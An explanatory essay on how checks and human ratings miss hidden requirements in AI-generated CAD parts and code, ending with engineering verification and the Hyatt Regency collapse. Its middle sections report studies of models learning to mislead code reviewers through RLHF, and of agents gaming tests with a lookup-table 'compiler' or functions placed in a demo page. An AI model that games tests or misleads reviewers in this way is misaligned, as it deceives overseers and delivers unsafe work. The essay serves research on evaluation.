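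### Rewarding validity alone

In *DrawScore*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B to write CAD programs, first by imitation and then with one of several rewards, and tested each version on 153 parts. One reward was a single basic check: 1 for a valid solid and 0 for anything else.

The paper's own measure, also called DrawScore, compares the lines, including hidden ones, in three engineering-drawing views of the generated part and the original. It gives small features more weight than volume overlap does. If a missing hole is half as wide and half as deep, it has an eighth of the effect on volume overlap but half the effect on DrawScore. Among 1,007 designs by existing CAD agents with a volume overlap of at least 0.95, 19% had a DrawScore below 0.95.

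| Reward after imitation | Valid solids | Volume overlap | Surface accuracy (F-score) | DrawScore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 75.2% | 0.338 | 0.307 | 0.242 |
| Valid solid | 86.9% | 0.358 | 0.191 | 0.199 |
| Distance between sharp edges | 84.3% | 0.376 | 0.313 | 0.220 |
| Volume overlap | 93.5% | 0.484 | 0.407 | 0.263 |
| DrawScore | 89.5% | 0.445 | 0.369 | 0.272 |

Rewarding validity made more programs work, but surface accuracy fell by more than a third and DrawScore by almost a fifth. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model tended towards coarser shapes. Volume overlap and accuracy at sharp edges rose slightly, though the rise in overlap may come entirely from having more valid solids. If the overlap score counts invalid programs as zero, the average for valid programs fell from 0.45 to 0.41.

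This resembles the flat slab that appeared under DSO's figurines after too much training. In both cases, the model improved on the check by getting worse at something the check didn't measure. The reward for sharp edges, which lowered DrawScore, is a milder case. Smooth outlines have no sharp edges, so that reward gave the model no reason to get them right.

A separate reward for validity may not be necessary. Rewarding volume overlap produced more valid solids than rewarding validity did, because an invalid program produces no solid to overlap with anything. The comparison is not quite even, as the validity run had half as many training steps. When Chen and colleagues continued the validity run with DrawScore as the reward, surface accuracy recovered to 0.369 and the share of valid solids rose to 90.2%.

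Zhai and colleagues warn in *ConCAD* that rewarding a model only for producing programs that run can drive it towards trivial shapes such as a cube. They don't test that reward by itself, but their other experiments show a similar effect. When they rewarded programs for running and for using the same kinds of operations and relations as the original, the score for relations such as holes sharing an axis rose slightly, from 0.903 to 0.908, while volume overlap fell from 0.717 to 0.654. Adding overlap to the reward improved both, to 0.913 and 0.734.

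That last reward was a plain weighted sum, so this kind of reward doesn't always backfire. Many CAD generators use one. The reward in *PR-CAD* (An, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), for example, adds up scores for likeness, format, execution and length, and includes no physical requirement. A sum is less risky when the criteria tend to improve together, as overlap and shared axes often do. In PhyCAD the criteria conflict, because thicker material reduces stress but adds mass.

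### Running the analysis during design

Agents that run FEA while designing a part can correct that part. *Physics-in-the-Loop* (Berger, Usama and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one AI agent plans a part, another writes the program, and two more review the geometry and the strength. The agents have up to ten attempts to reach a safety factor between 2 and 5, meaning that the material yields at a stress two to five times the highest stress in the part.

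With feedback from FEA, 49 of 83 designs (59.0%) were in the target range, compared with 6 of 27 (22.2%) when the reviewers judged only by appearance. The second group is small, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the designs made without FEA were too strong, including 80% of Gemini 3 Flash's. The agents evidently added material when they couldn't measure strength, which supports the suspicion that Claude Opus 5's designs in PhyCAD were too heavy.

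The 59.0% figure covers only the safety factor. In the same study, 85.7% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's designs extended outside the permitted space, so a part could have the right strength and still not fit. Berger and colleagues found that designs tended to become less stable after many attempts. They suggest that agents need a way to recognize when a design is beyond repair.

*Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (Son, Park and colleagues, 2026) sets harder tasks. Its 50 briefs come from sources such as engineering standards and student competitions, and 30 of them require several parts that fit together. One is for an off-road vehicle frame that survives a rollover. In 400 first attempts by GPT and Claude models, no design met every requirement in its brief. After one round of FEA feedback, one of 400 did.

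The average share of requirements met improved more quickly. GPT-5.5 met about 16% on its first attempts and 38.8% after one round of feedback. In a longer run that added a planning step, pictures from 21 angles and up to ten attempts per brief, it met 60.5% of the requirements, and nine of the 50 designs passed completely. That run averaged 68 minutes of model time per brief.

One of the larger improvements came when the reports began to include how far a design had missed each limit, not just whether it had passed. PhyCAD's ranking within levels provides the same kind of information during training. However, Son and colleagues made several changes during a single long run, so they can't cleanly separate the effect of each.

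The nine successes came from different kinds of repair. A steel column passed after the agent added bracing, a real structural improvement. A spacecraft panel kept its outline while its mass per square metre fell from about 70 kilograms to 4.2. In three cases, including part of a prosthetic leg, the design was already strong enough, and the main repair was to label its mass or test results so that the checker could find them. Son and colleagues classified the main repair as invisible in pictures for five of the nine. A rater comparing pictures of those five before and after repair would have had little reason to prefer the version that passed.

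A robot's launcher passed after the agent replaced its detailed parts with a simpler solid body, which was easier to analyse and had lower stress. The requirements covered stress and deformation, so passing them is weak evidence that the launcher would still work.

Newer models can do more with few simulations. Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, gave GPT-6 Astra a magnesium stent, a mesh tube that holds a blood vessel open. The agent could change about 1,650 dimensions and run up to 15 simulations of about two hours each. It reduced the strain in the stent's most strained bends by 32%, for $19 in model costs. Tosca, an established industrial shape-optimization program, managed about a tenth with the same simulation limit. When the researchers secretly shuffled the strain results among the bends, the agent no longer aimed its changes at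 the most strained bends, so it was using the simulation as well as general knowledge.

Starostina and colleagues guarded against misleading gains. They counted designs that crashed the simulation towards the 15 runs. They also set the limit on stent shortening in millimetres rather than as a percentage, because an agent could meet a percentage limit by starting with a longer stent.

They also ran one of the agent's earlier designs through a more detailed simulation that the agent had never used. It included crimping, the step that squeezes the stent onto a balloon before insertion. The design's bends were 14% less strained than the original's, and its worst spot had 63% less damage. But it needed about 16% more force to crimp, and neighbouring tips touched when it was fully crimped. The agent could not have detected either problem because the simpler simulation left out crimping.

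A person still has to set up the simulation. Starostina and colleagues found that weaker language models accept incorrect set-ups and report success.

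## Computer programs that convince a human reviewer

The studies of 3D objects show that raters often overlook function, but few of them measure whether training on ratings makes function worse. To measure that, researchers need a reliable verdict on every artifact the generator makes before and after training. Printing and testing thousands of mugs would be impractical, but computer programs are much easier to check. A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the right answer, and researchers can hide a large set of these tests from both the generator and the raters.

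Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used hidden tests in this way in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They trained a language model with 7 billion parameters, small by today's standards, on a collection of programming problems called APPS. Each problem has 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

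### What reviewers approved and what the tests found

Developers would normally train a reward model on reviewers' verdicts, but Wen and colleagues had too few verdicts on programs. In a pilot study, reviewers mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own, averaging 2.4 per program. The researchers therefore rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. This reward correlated with the reviewers' verdicts at 0.59, almost as strongly as reviewers' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). The full set of tests had a weaker correlation with the verdicts (0.49).

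Ten students with Python experience then judged programs that the model had written before and after this training for 250 problems. They didn't know which version had written each program. They had ten minutes per program, could write and run their own tests, and earned up to $9 for a confident, correct verdict.

After the model's training, reviewers approved 14.3 percentage points more of its programs, but the full tests showed hardly any rise in correctness. The reviewers' verdicts were wrong for 31.3% of programs before training and 45.7% after. On problems the model got wrong both before and after training, the reviewers accepted 29.6% of the earlier programs and 47.9% of the later ones.

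The reviewers checked the trained model's programs no less carefully than the original model's, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. But incorrect programs from the original model typically failed the reviewer's first test, whereas incorrect programs from the trained model could pass all three to five tests that a reviewer wrote. The trained model's incorrect programs were also harder to read, with more branching and fewer helper functions, the small named pieces that each do one job. In one example, the original model's program passed 58.3% of the full tests, and its clear layout made the error easy to find. The trained model's program was tangled and passed only 26.8% of the full tests, but it passed every test the reviewer tried.

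So some programs got worse, but average correctness did not fall. The clearer damage was that reviewers became worse at recognizing bad programs.

This can happen even if no program gets worse. Suppose that 70 of 100 incorrect programs fail on simple inputs and the other 30 fail only on difficult ones. Training on simple inputs fixes those failures in all 70, but only 10 become fully correct, and the other 60 still fail on difficult inputs. A reviewer who tries only simple inputs would have approved 30 programs before training and now approves all 100, although 90 are still wrong. People may now use many programs that they would have thrown away when the faults were obvious.

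Wen and colleagues also trained a version on all the tests. Correctness rose, and reviewers accepted incorrect programs far less often than after the two-test training. Reviewers' overall approval also rose less, so a developer who chose between the two trained versions by approval could have picked the less correct one.

### Objections to the experiment

Reviewers had ten minutes to check an algorithm, and a professional with an hour might have caught more errors. Wen and colleagues anticipate this objection, noting that people who rate models on public sites often spend about a minute. A more serious limit is that the study had only ten reviewers. The error rate rose for nine of them, but the increase was barely significant by the usual statistical threshold (p = 0.049).

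The reward is also open to question because it came from two tests, not from people. The experiment shows the effect of training with a reward that closely imitates a hurried reviewer. A reward model trained on real verdicts might have favored other qualities, including readable code.

The most detailed criticism comes from Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code for the experiments, including the code for a second task, answering questions about long stories. The training software cut the stories so short that 86–88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward model received none of the story. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training,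 the reverse of the original finding. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, although the original paper doesn't mention it.

Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the programming experiment with people, but they found that the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens (word fragments). The token limit may have favored dense programs, which could explain part of the loss of readability. It is a weaker explanation for why incorrect programs passed the reviewers' own tests, because rewarding programs for passing simple tests would directly produce that result.

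The programming result is therefore good evidence that approval can rise without any gain in correctness, but weaker evidence about how large the effect is in ordinary training. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

### Stronger models and raters who run the code

Human votes look more reliable in later studies of stronger models, at least for faults that show up in use. *BigCodeArena* (2025) collects votes from people who can run the competing programs. Two experienced programmers re-judged 470 of the comparisons and agreed with the original votes 80.4% and 86.0% of the time. The votes are therefore fairly consistent, but not necessarily right, since two people who try the same simple inputs will tend to agree.

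*WebCraftBench* (2026) compares raters' votes with automated tests of web applications. The two favored the same application in 168 of 197 pairs. Among the 50 pairs where the tests showed the clearest difference, they disagreed only once, when the rater preferred a polished application that crashes on its main function. *SWE-IF* (2025) similarly finds, across 31 language models, that correctness and instruction following together predict people's preferences much better than either does alone.

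None of the three repeats Wen and colleagues' experiment, because they compare finished programs and don't train a model on the votes. Agreement before training may not last once a model has learned from the votes which faults raters catch.

### Training on executable tests

Developers of coding models can now also get feedback from unit tests. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) argues that most coding tasks suit training on these tests because running the code is a reliable check that works at large scale. The Qwen developers' own models write candidate tests, and a majority vote decides which to keep. Voting can remove an error made by one model, but not a misunderstanding shared by most of the voting models.

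Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, report large gains from tests that human experts wrote. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 tasks. For changes to existing software, the reward was

R = G × (new checks passed / all new checks)

where G is 1 if everything that worked before still works, and 0 otherwise. A program that passes 3 of 12 new checks gets 0.25. One that passes all 12 but breaks a single old feature gets nothing, so G is a gate.

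The trained model did better on all six outside benchmarks that Mehta and colleagues tried. On DeepSWE, which asks for new features in existing software, its success rate rose from 31.0% to 43.4%. On a set of much longer projects, it completed 5 of 20 instead of 1. The gains on unfamiliar tasks suggest that the model had not just memorized the training tests. Mehta and colleagues didn't train a version without the gate, so they can't tell how much the gate contributed. Another limitation is that the benchmarks themselves consist of tests.

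Tests that an agent can run while it works have a weakness similar to a reviewer's favourite inputs. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents tests of individual features and withheld tests that combined them. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test does both in one query. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones. The gap between visible and hidden results was smaller for stronger models, but no model closed it completely. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the software.

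Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too strong. Combining features is harder than building them separately, so an agent could make an honest attempt and still fail. But one agent clearly exploited the tests. It wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the test inputs in a table instead of translating programs.

An agent can also pass every test without cheating and still deliver the wrong thing. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two agents to build a code library that other programmers could use to display data tables in their own applications. They judged the result with 222 tests run on a demonstration page that was supposed to use the library.

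In six runs without access to the tests, the agents built real libraries that passed between 148 and 189 of them. Of the twelve runs with access, eleven passed 221 or 222. But in seven of those eleven, the agent had put at least one major function directly into the demonstration page and left the library's version unused or missing. Ma and colleagues confirmed this by disabling parts of the libraries. When they disabled the resizing code in one of these libraries, all 29 resizing tests still passed, whereas doing the same in a properly connected library made 12 of them fail.

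Ma and colleagues did no training, and 18 runs are too few to show how common the problem is. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites suggestive evidence that training matters. On one benchmark, DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in the set-up in 0.6% of cases, while a version with further reinforcement learning did so in 13.9%.

### Software that works but is not secure

Even good functional tests can miss some requirements. A program that imports documents can handle every ordinary file correctly and still let a specially made file overwrite other data on the server. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, measured how often working code has such flaws. They created 450 tasks in seven programming languages from 150 real vulnerabilities by removing the affected code, which ranged from one function to a large part of the project. The instructions describe what the software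 must do but never mention security. One set of hidden tests then checks whether the software does what the instructions describe, and another attacks it.

The six agents they tested passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both functional and secure on only 25.1%. Wu and colleagues reran four of the agents with one added sentence asking for secure code:

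| Agent | Works | Works and is secure | Works and is secure, with the reminder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 19.1% |

The reminder helped three of the four a lot, with little or no loss of functionality. They could evidently avoid many of the flaws but didn't do so unasked. The reminder did little to prevent flaws that depend on an unstated policy, such as which data a reply may reveal.

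In one task, models had to write a service that imports archives of text files. Kimi-K3 wrote the service, then wrote 33 checks and fixed a bug they exposed. Its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests because it used a file reader that creates any kind of object an uploaded file names. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a restricted version of the same reader and passed every test. Someone trying the services with normal files would see no difference.

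These percentages don't describe software in general, because every task comes from a place where earlier programmers had made a security mistake, and Wu and colleagues favored difficult cases. Both leading agents also have successors now. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) supports the broad finding, reporting exploitable flaws in over 70% of the working code that agents wrote. The corresponding figure for GPT-5.6 Sol without the reminder, calculated from the table, is 72%.

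The true share of secure programs may be lower still because, as *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) points out, a failed security test proves that a flaw exists, but a passed one rules out only the attacks it includes. Security tests are also not enough on their own, since a program that does nothing passes them all. Wu and colleagues therefore count a program only if it passes both the functional and the security tests.

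### From programs to physical objects

Wen and colleagues' model came to fool its reviewers through a process that has little to do with software. If people test a model's mugs by filling them with cold water, training on their verdicts would tend to remove the leaks that cold water reveals. Mugs that crack when filled with hot tea would remain, and they would pass inspection more often than the old leaky ones did. No one has measured this for generated objects, so the size of the effect is unknown.

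The remedy of training on better tests carries over less well to printed objects. A unit test runs the actual program, while a simulator tests a model of the object, and the results can depend heavily on the simulator, as the differences between MuJoCo and Isaac Gym showed. Printed copies of one design also differ from each other, whereas copies of a program are identical.

Physical checks can also be far slower. Mehta and colleagues ran their checks after each of about 13,800 training attempts. If each run took two hours, like the stent simulations, running them one after another would take more than three years. Simple simulations, such as the drop test used for DSO, are much faster.

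One advantage of physical tests is that a single result often covers many similar cases. A shelf that holds 10 kilograms will almost certainly hold 9 in the same position, whereas a program can handle 999 entries and crash on the thousandth.

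## How engineers check what cannot be seen, and the Hyatt Regency collapse

Loading a shelf with 10 kilograms shows whether it is strong enough only if someone has decided that it must hold 10 kilograms. Engineers set such requirements before they design anything, then plan how to check that the design meets each one. A kitchen step stool is simple enough to illustrate the whole process.

### Demands and wishes

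The usual division of a requirements list into demands and wishes comes from Pahl, Beitz and colleagues, in *Engineering Design*, a textbook. As Becattini and Cascini (2014), in *General-Purpose Requirements Checklist for Improving the Completeness of a Design Specification*, summarize the division, demands are compulsory and wishes are not. A demand therefore works as a gate, while designers can give up some of one wish to get more of another. Part of the list for the stool might be:

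| Requirement | Kind | How to check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carries a 120-kilogram person anywhere on the step | Demand | Calculate, then load a real stool |
| Stays upright when the person stands at the edge | Demand | Load the edge of a real stool |
| Has a label stating the maximum load | Demand | Look |
| An adult can unfold it with one hand | Demand | Have several adults try |
| Weighs as little as possible | Wish | Weigh it |
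| Looks good in a kitchen | Wish | Ask people to compare designs |

Preference votes are a perfectly good check for the last line. They become a problem when they replace the other five.

Designers can't easily tell when the list is complete. *Checklist for Generating Requirements*, a chapter of an open textbook, advises them to write down as many requirements as they can from several points of view, such as the people affected or the stages of the product's life, then separate hard requirements from wishes and remove duplicates. Lists of 40 or 50 requirements are not uncommon. Using these points of view, the stool's designers might add that it must not trap the fingers of a toddler in the kitchen and that it must survive the damp cupboard where it spends most of its time.

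Becattini and Cascini point out that the well-known checklists don't guarantee a complete list, so designers still depend on their own experience. They suggest asking what the product should do, what harm it could do, and what resources it needs. Horber, Schleich and Wartzack (2020), in *Conceptual Model for (Semi-) Automated Derivation of Evaluation Criteria in Requirements Modelling*, warn that forgotten requirements can lead to wrong decisions much later, when designers use the list to choose between designs.

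### Verifying and validating the stool

To verify that a product meets each requirement on its list, NASA uses four methods:

- Analysis predicts how the product will behave, by calculation or simulation. Engineers generally use it when they don't yet have a product to test.
- Inspection means looking at the product or its drawings. If a safety pin must carry a red flag with certain words on it, someone can simply look at the flag.
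- Demonstration means using the product to show that it can do something, without collecting detailed data. A pilot can sit in a mock-up of a cockpit to show that every control is within reach.
- Testing means using the product under controlled conditions and taking measurements. It needs the most resources of the four.

Voting on pictures is closest to inspection, but an inspector has a list and voters usually don't.

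Validation tests a product in the conditions where people will use it. The stool, like the sealed mug with its watertight mesh, could pass every check in the table and still fail in use, for example by sliding on wet tiles. A few weeks in real kitchens would probably reveal the problem. In a talk to systems engineers, Scukanec and van Gaasbeek (2011) apply the same distinction to requirements. Engineers can verify that the requirements are correct and complete, and validate that they represent what the customer needs. If they do this well, they could account for wet floors before anyone builds a stool.

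NASA also separates checks on a design from checks on each copy. Engineers verify a design once, unless it changes, and then run a smaller set of acceptance checks on every unit to find manufacturing faults. A factory could load one stool until it breaks and check only the joints of the rest. Someone who prints a stool at home would need to check that copy.

### Safety factors and failure modes

Suppose the step is a wooden board 200 millimetres wide and 18 thick, resting on supports 400 millimetres apart. A 120-kilogram person standing in the middle pushes down with about 1,200 newtons. The highest stress in the board is

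stress = 3 · F · L / (2 · b · h²)

where F is the force, L the distance between supports, b the width and h the thickness. This gives about 11 MPa. If the wood breaks at 40 MPa, the safety factor is 40/11, or about 3.6.

The margin allows for things the calculation leaves out. If someone lands hard on the step and briefly doubles the force, the stress rises to 22 MPa. If a knot also weakens the wood by a quarter, its strength falls to 30 MPa, so the step still holds.

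Stress is inversely proportional to the square of the board's thickness. A 9-millimetre board would have four times the stress, 44 MPa, and would break under a 120-kilogram person. If the step has a deep rim around it, the two stools look identical from the side and from above.

A safety factor covers only the failures that someone has calculated. To find others, engineers use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which they go through the parts one by one and ask how each could fail and what would happen next. In a common version, they score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood, and how hard it would be to detect in time, then multiply the scores. A glued leg joint that gives way without warning might score 9 × 2 × 5 = 90. Paint that scratches easily might score 2 × 8 × 6 = 96 and rank higher, so a severe enough failure needs attention whatever its total. NASA notes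 that an FMEA often identifies new concerns that call for extra verification. For the stool, that might mean pulling on a glued joint until it fails, since nobody can see the glue.

Standards and codes record what earlier engineers learned, so designers don't have to work all this out from scratch. The Missouri Court of Appeals, in *Duncan v. Missouri Bd. for Architects, Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors* (1988), explains that a steel company's non-engineering staff can design a simple connection by looking it up in the manual of the American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC) and following the directions. Software can apply some rules of this kind automatically, such as the minimum wall thickness in *CADEngBench*.

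The last step is independent review. In *Hyatt Regency Skywalk Collapse Remembered*, Bernhardt (2016) recommends that engineers check their own work and that a second experienced engineer then go through the calculations and drawings. The second check helps because someone who forgot that the stool has to fold might well forget it again when checking the design.

### The walkways and their rods

The case behind Bernhardt's advice is the collapse of two walkways in the lobby of the Hyatt Regency Hotel in Kansas City during a dance on 17 July 1981. The National Bureau of Standards' *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982), the federal report on the causes, lists 113 people killed and 186 injured, while the Missouri court's opinion gives 114 deaths.

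The walkways crossed the lobby at the second and fourth floors, one directly above the other. Each rested on three steel beams and on supports at its ends. A hanger rod passed through each end of each beam, and a nut and washer on the rod held the beam up from below.

In the original design, each rod ran in one piece from the roof through the fourth-floor beam to the second-floor beam. During construction, the steel fabricator replaced each long rod with two shorter ones. One connected the roof to the fourth-floor beam. The other hung from the same beam, about 10 centimetres further in, and carried the second floor.

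A free-body calculation shows what this did. The engineer considers one piece of a structure on its own and writes down every force on it. If the piece is at rest, the upward and downward forces must be equal. The piece here is one end of a fourth-floor beam.

Each beam carries half of the walkway span on either side of it, which adds up to one full span. According to the National Bureau of Standards, a typical fourth-floor span weighs 73 kilonewtons (kN) and has to carry another 107 kN of people, for a total of about 180 kN. The beam has a rod at each end, so each end takes a load P of 90 kN, roughly the weight of nine tonnes. The second-floor load is almost the same.

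With one continuous rod, the fourth floor pushes the beam down with force P, and the nut pushes it up with force N. The second floor pulls on the rod and not on the beam. Therefore

N − P = 0, so N = P = 90 kN

With two rods, the second floor hangs from the fourth-floor beam, and its rod pulls that beam down with a further P:

N − P − P = 0, so N = 2P = 180 kN

The Bureau's figure is 181 kN. When two people hang from one rope, each has to hold only their own weight. If the lower one lets go and grabs the other's ankles, the upper one's hands have to hold the weight of both.

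The walkways weigh the same in both designs, and the force on the roof is also the same, since the upper part of the rod carries 2P either way. Someone comparing pictures of the two designs would see a rod that had moved by the width of a hand, and might reasonably think the change was harmless.

### What the connections could carry

The National Bureau of Standards built copies of the connections, loaded them in a laboratory, and tested pieces of the wreckage. It compared the results with the Kansas City Building Code, whose rules for steel came from the AISC. The lowest applicable safety factor was 1.67, so a connection with a design load of 181 kN should have been able to carry at least 302 kN.

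| Fourth-floor connection | One continuous rod | Two rods, as built |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design load | 90 kN | 181 kN |
| Capacity expected under the code | 151 kN | 302 kN |
| Capacity estimated from tests | 91 kN | 83 kN |
| Share of expected capacity | 60% | 27% |

The change made a bad design much worse. The original connection would not have met the code either, but the Bureau concluded that it could have carried the loads present that evening.

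Those loads were modest. The code's allowance for people corresponds to about 1,200 average adults on the two walkways together, and the Bureau estimated from a videotape that at most 63 were there. The most heavily loaded connection carried about 95 kN, of which only 11 kN came from people. Its estimated capacity was 81 kN, less than the 84 kN it carried when the walkways were empty. The walkways had nevertheless stood for about a year, which is possible because the capacity estimate is uncertain, with a range of 73 to 90 kN.

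The Bureau also found that dancing added little to the load and that neither the materials nor the workmanship played a significant role, so better steelwork built to the same drawings would not have solved the problem. If any one of the six fourth-floor connections failed, the others could not take over its load, and both walkways would fall.

There may have been visible warnings. *Hyatt Failure from the Perspective of a Forensic Engineer* calculates that the walkways' weight alone would have permanently bent the connections by a large amount, and raises the question of why nobody noticed. WJE, an engineering firm, mentions a report that a worker covering the walkways with drywall saw a beam bending. The finished drywall would have hidden the steel from anyone in the lobby.

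### Who should have made the calculation

The calculation takes a few lines, but nobody did it. According to the Missouri Court of Appeals, the project engineer testified that he had meant the fabricator, Havens Steel, to design the connections. Havens took the engineer's drawings to mean that he had already designed the connections. His early sketches included information about the loads, but the final drawings left some of it out, so Havens had less reason to suspect the work was unfinished.

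Accounts of the rod change differ somewhat. Bernhardt writes that the structural engineers' project manager approved it conditionally and asked for a formal request, which the fabricator never sent. Rechtien, an engineer and lawyer, writes in *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited* (2014) that the project engineer approved the change and vouched for it without doing the work needed to confirm it was safe. In both accounts, no one calculated the new load.

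The drawings with two rods carried review stamps from the contractor, the structural engineer and the architect, but the stamps don't show what each reviewer examined. Rechtien notes that the engineering firm's policy required a detailed review of connections like these, but that they got only a technician's review of sizes and materials. Bernhardt adds that the technician questioned the strength of the rods' steel, and the project manager answered from memory. The question came up again after part of the lobby roof failed during construction, and again nobody followed it up.

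Each check therefore needs a named person who has to produce the result. TU Braunschweig's *Requirement List*, a guide for design students, includes responsibilities in the list itself, and NASA's outline for a verification plan has a section on who does what. Missouri law already made the engineer who sealed the drawings responsible for the connections, whether or not he designed them himself, but this had not ensured that anyone did the calculation. The state board later revoked his licence, the project engineer's licence and the firm's certificate, and the court upheld the decision.

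### Checks after a change and checks nobody required

The rod change also shows why engineers have to repeat checks when a design changes, and why they have to choose those checks carefully. The change barely affected the force in each rod but doubled the force between the nut and the beam, so rechecking only the rods would have missed the problem.

A change made to satisfy one requirement can affect another. During the design review, the architects agreed to cover the walkways' steel with drywall to protect it from fire. The National Bureau of Standards estimated that the drywall made up about 13% of a typical span's weight, and it isn't clear whether the engineers changed any structural details to allow for it. Similarly, if an AI agent editing a CAD program thickens a shelf to make it stiffer, the shelf may pass its own test while the extra weight overloads the bracket.

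In a routine review of the walkways' steel, city officials wrote six pages of notes by hand, all about how long it would withstand a fire. The steel got its fire protection, but the notes don't cover the strength of the connections. During construction, a private inspection firm checked bolted joints but reported that it couldn't reach those on the hanging walkways. Testing them with a wrench would have shown only whether the nuts were tight, not whether the beams were strong enough to keep the nuts from pulling through.

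Safety factors offer limited protection against an error this large. A factor of 1.67 allows for a load two-thirds higher than expected, but the rod change doubled the load. If the engineers had designed the original connection exactly to the code, with a capacity of 151 kN, it would still have held the 95 kN present that evening after the change, which would probably have saved the people in the lobby. But it would have been too weak for its new design load of 181 kN.

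### Codes and new designs

After the collapse and other failures, a committee of the US House of Representatives suggested that building codes require structural inspections of critical components. Bernhardt notes that the International Building Code now requires them. But code committees may take years to accept a new material, and a code that lists approved designs can exclude a sound design that isn't listed. For example, a code for stools that required solid wood at least 18 millimetres thick would forbid a thinner board with ribs underneath, even if it was stronger.

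Delay can also undermine the checks. The hotel was a fast-track project, in which construction often began before the design was complete. People under such schedule pressure are tempted to postpone a slow review, and the formal request for the rod change never arrived.

Supporters of performance-based codes reply that a rule can specify the result and leave the method to the designer. The stool code could require the step to carry 3,600 newtons at its centre for a minute without breaking, which would allow the ribbed board and any other design that passes. The designer would then have to provide evidence that the step meets the requirement.

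The Hyatt connection was itself not among the designs suggested in the AISC manual, and it lacked the stiffeners or bearing plates that usually spread a concentrated load. The National Bureau of Standards did not rule out unlisted connections, but it said nobody could be reasonably certain of this one's strength without test data or a properly validated model. Within a year of the collapse, the Bureau produced such data and found that laboratory tests could predict the connections' strength. Had someone run those tests in 1979, the results would have kept this design from being used.

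Open rules take more work and expertise to apply. Looking up a listed connection is quick and doesn't require an engineer, but a new one needs tests and someone competent to judge them. A listed design may also protect against dangers the designer has never heard of. The 18-millimetre rule gives some protection against damp and knots without mentioning either. A load test on a new, dry stool doesn't cover them unless someone adds them.

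## What the cases share and how preferences and checks can be combined

The checks that researchers run on generated artifacts have gaps, just as a load test on a dry stool can't show what damp will do to it. In several of the cases below, nobody voted on the designs, so the second column describes what a rater would have seen.

| Case | What a rater sees | Hidden requirement | Check | When it happens | What it misses |
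| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Household objects from TRELLIS | A rotating 3D object | The mug is open, the vase is hollow | Edge count for watertightness | Before printing | Sealed tops, solid vases |
| DSO figurines | The outside of a figure | It stands by itself | Simulated drop test | During training | Unwanted slabs, sparse filling, bumps |
| SEG models | The outside of a model | It prints with little support | Calculation of support volume | During training | Total plastic, better print positions |
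| BrickGPT designs | The finished model | The bricks hold together | Calculation of forces | During generation | Whether the whole model topples |
| Parts tested by Singh and colleagues | A picture of the part | Its dimensions can change without damage | Rebuilding and structural analysis | After generation | Real loads, access for cutters |
| Parts tested by Cui and colleagues | A picture of the part | It is stiff, strong and light enough | Structural analysis | During training | Sideways loads, the part's real purpose |
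| Programs in Wen and colleagues' study | Code and the results of a few tests | Right answers on difficult inputs | A large set of hidden tests | Before and after training | Readability, security |
| Hyatt Regency walkways | Drawings | The upper beams can carry two floors | A few lines of calculation | After the collapse | Nothing relevant, but it came too late |

Some of these gaps exist because nobody wrote the requirement down. A more accurate simulator would not have prevented the slabs under the figurines, because a slab does hold a figurine up. Other gaps exist because the simulator simplifies the object, for example by treating a printed figure as solid plastic. A more accurate simulator would help with those.

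Of these studies, only the one by Wen and colleagues measured both people's approval and actual function before and after training, and it looked at programs. It is therefore still unclear how often training on ratings makes 3D objects worse.

Human raters and automated tests tend to miss different faults, which is a good reason to use both. A developer then needs a rule for combining a rater's vote and a test result into one choice.

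### Sums, gates and levels

Suppose design A scores 9 out of 10 for looks and fails a load test, while design B scores 6 and passes.

| Rule | Winner | If every design fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Looks plus a bonus of 2 for passing | A, by 9 to 8 | The best-looking one wins |
| Gate, then preference | B | The user gets nothing |
| Ordered levels | B | The best of the failures wins |
| Looks minus a penalty λ for failing | A if λ is below 3, B if it is above | The best-looking one wins |

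A bonus of 4 for passing would have given B the higher total, but a design that scores 10 for looks and fails would still beat one that scores 5 and passes. If looks are scored from 0 to 10, only a bonus above 10 ensures that every working design beats every failing one. With a bonus that large, the sum ranks designs exactly as ordered levels would.

Summing scores is the right way to handle qualities that are desirable but not required, such as the stool's low weight and its looks. A pass/fail limit on weight would reject a beautiful stool for being ten grams too heavy.

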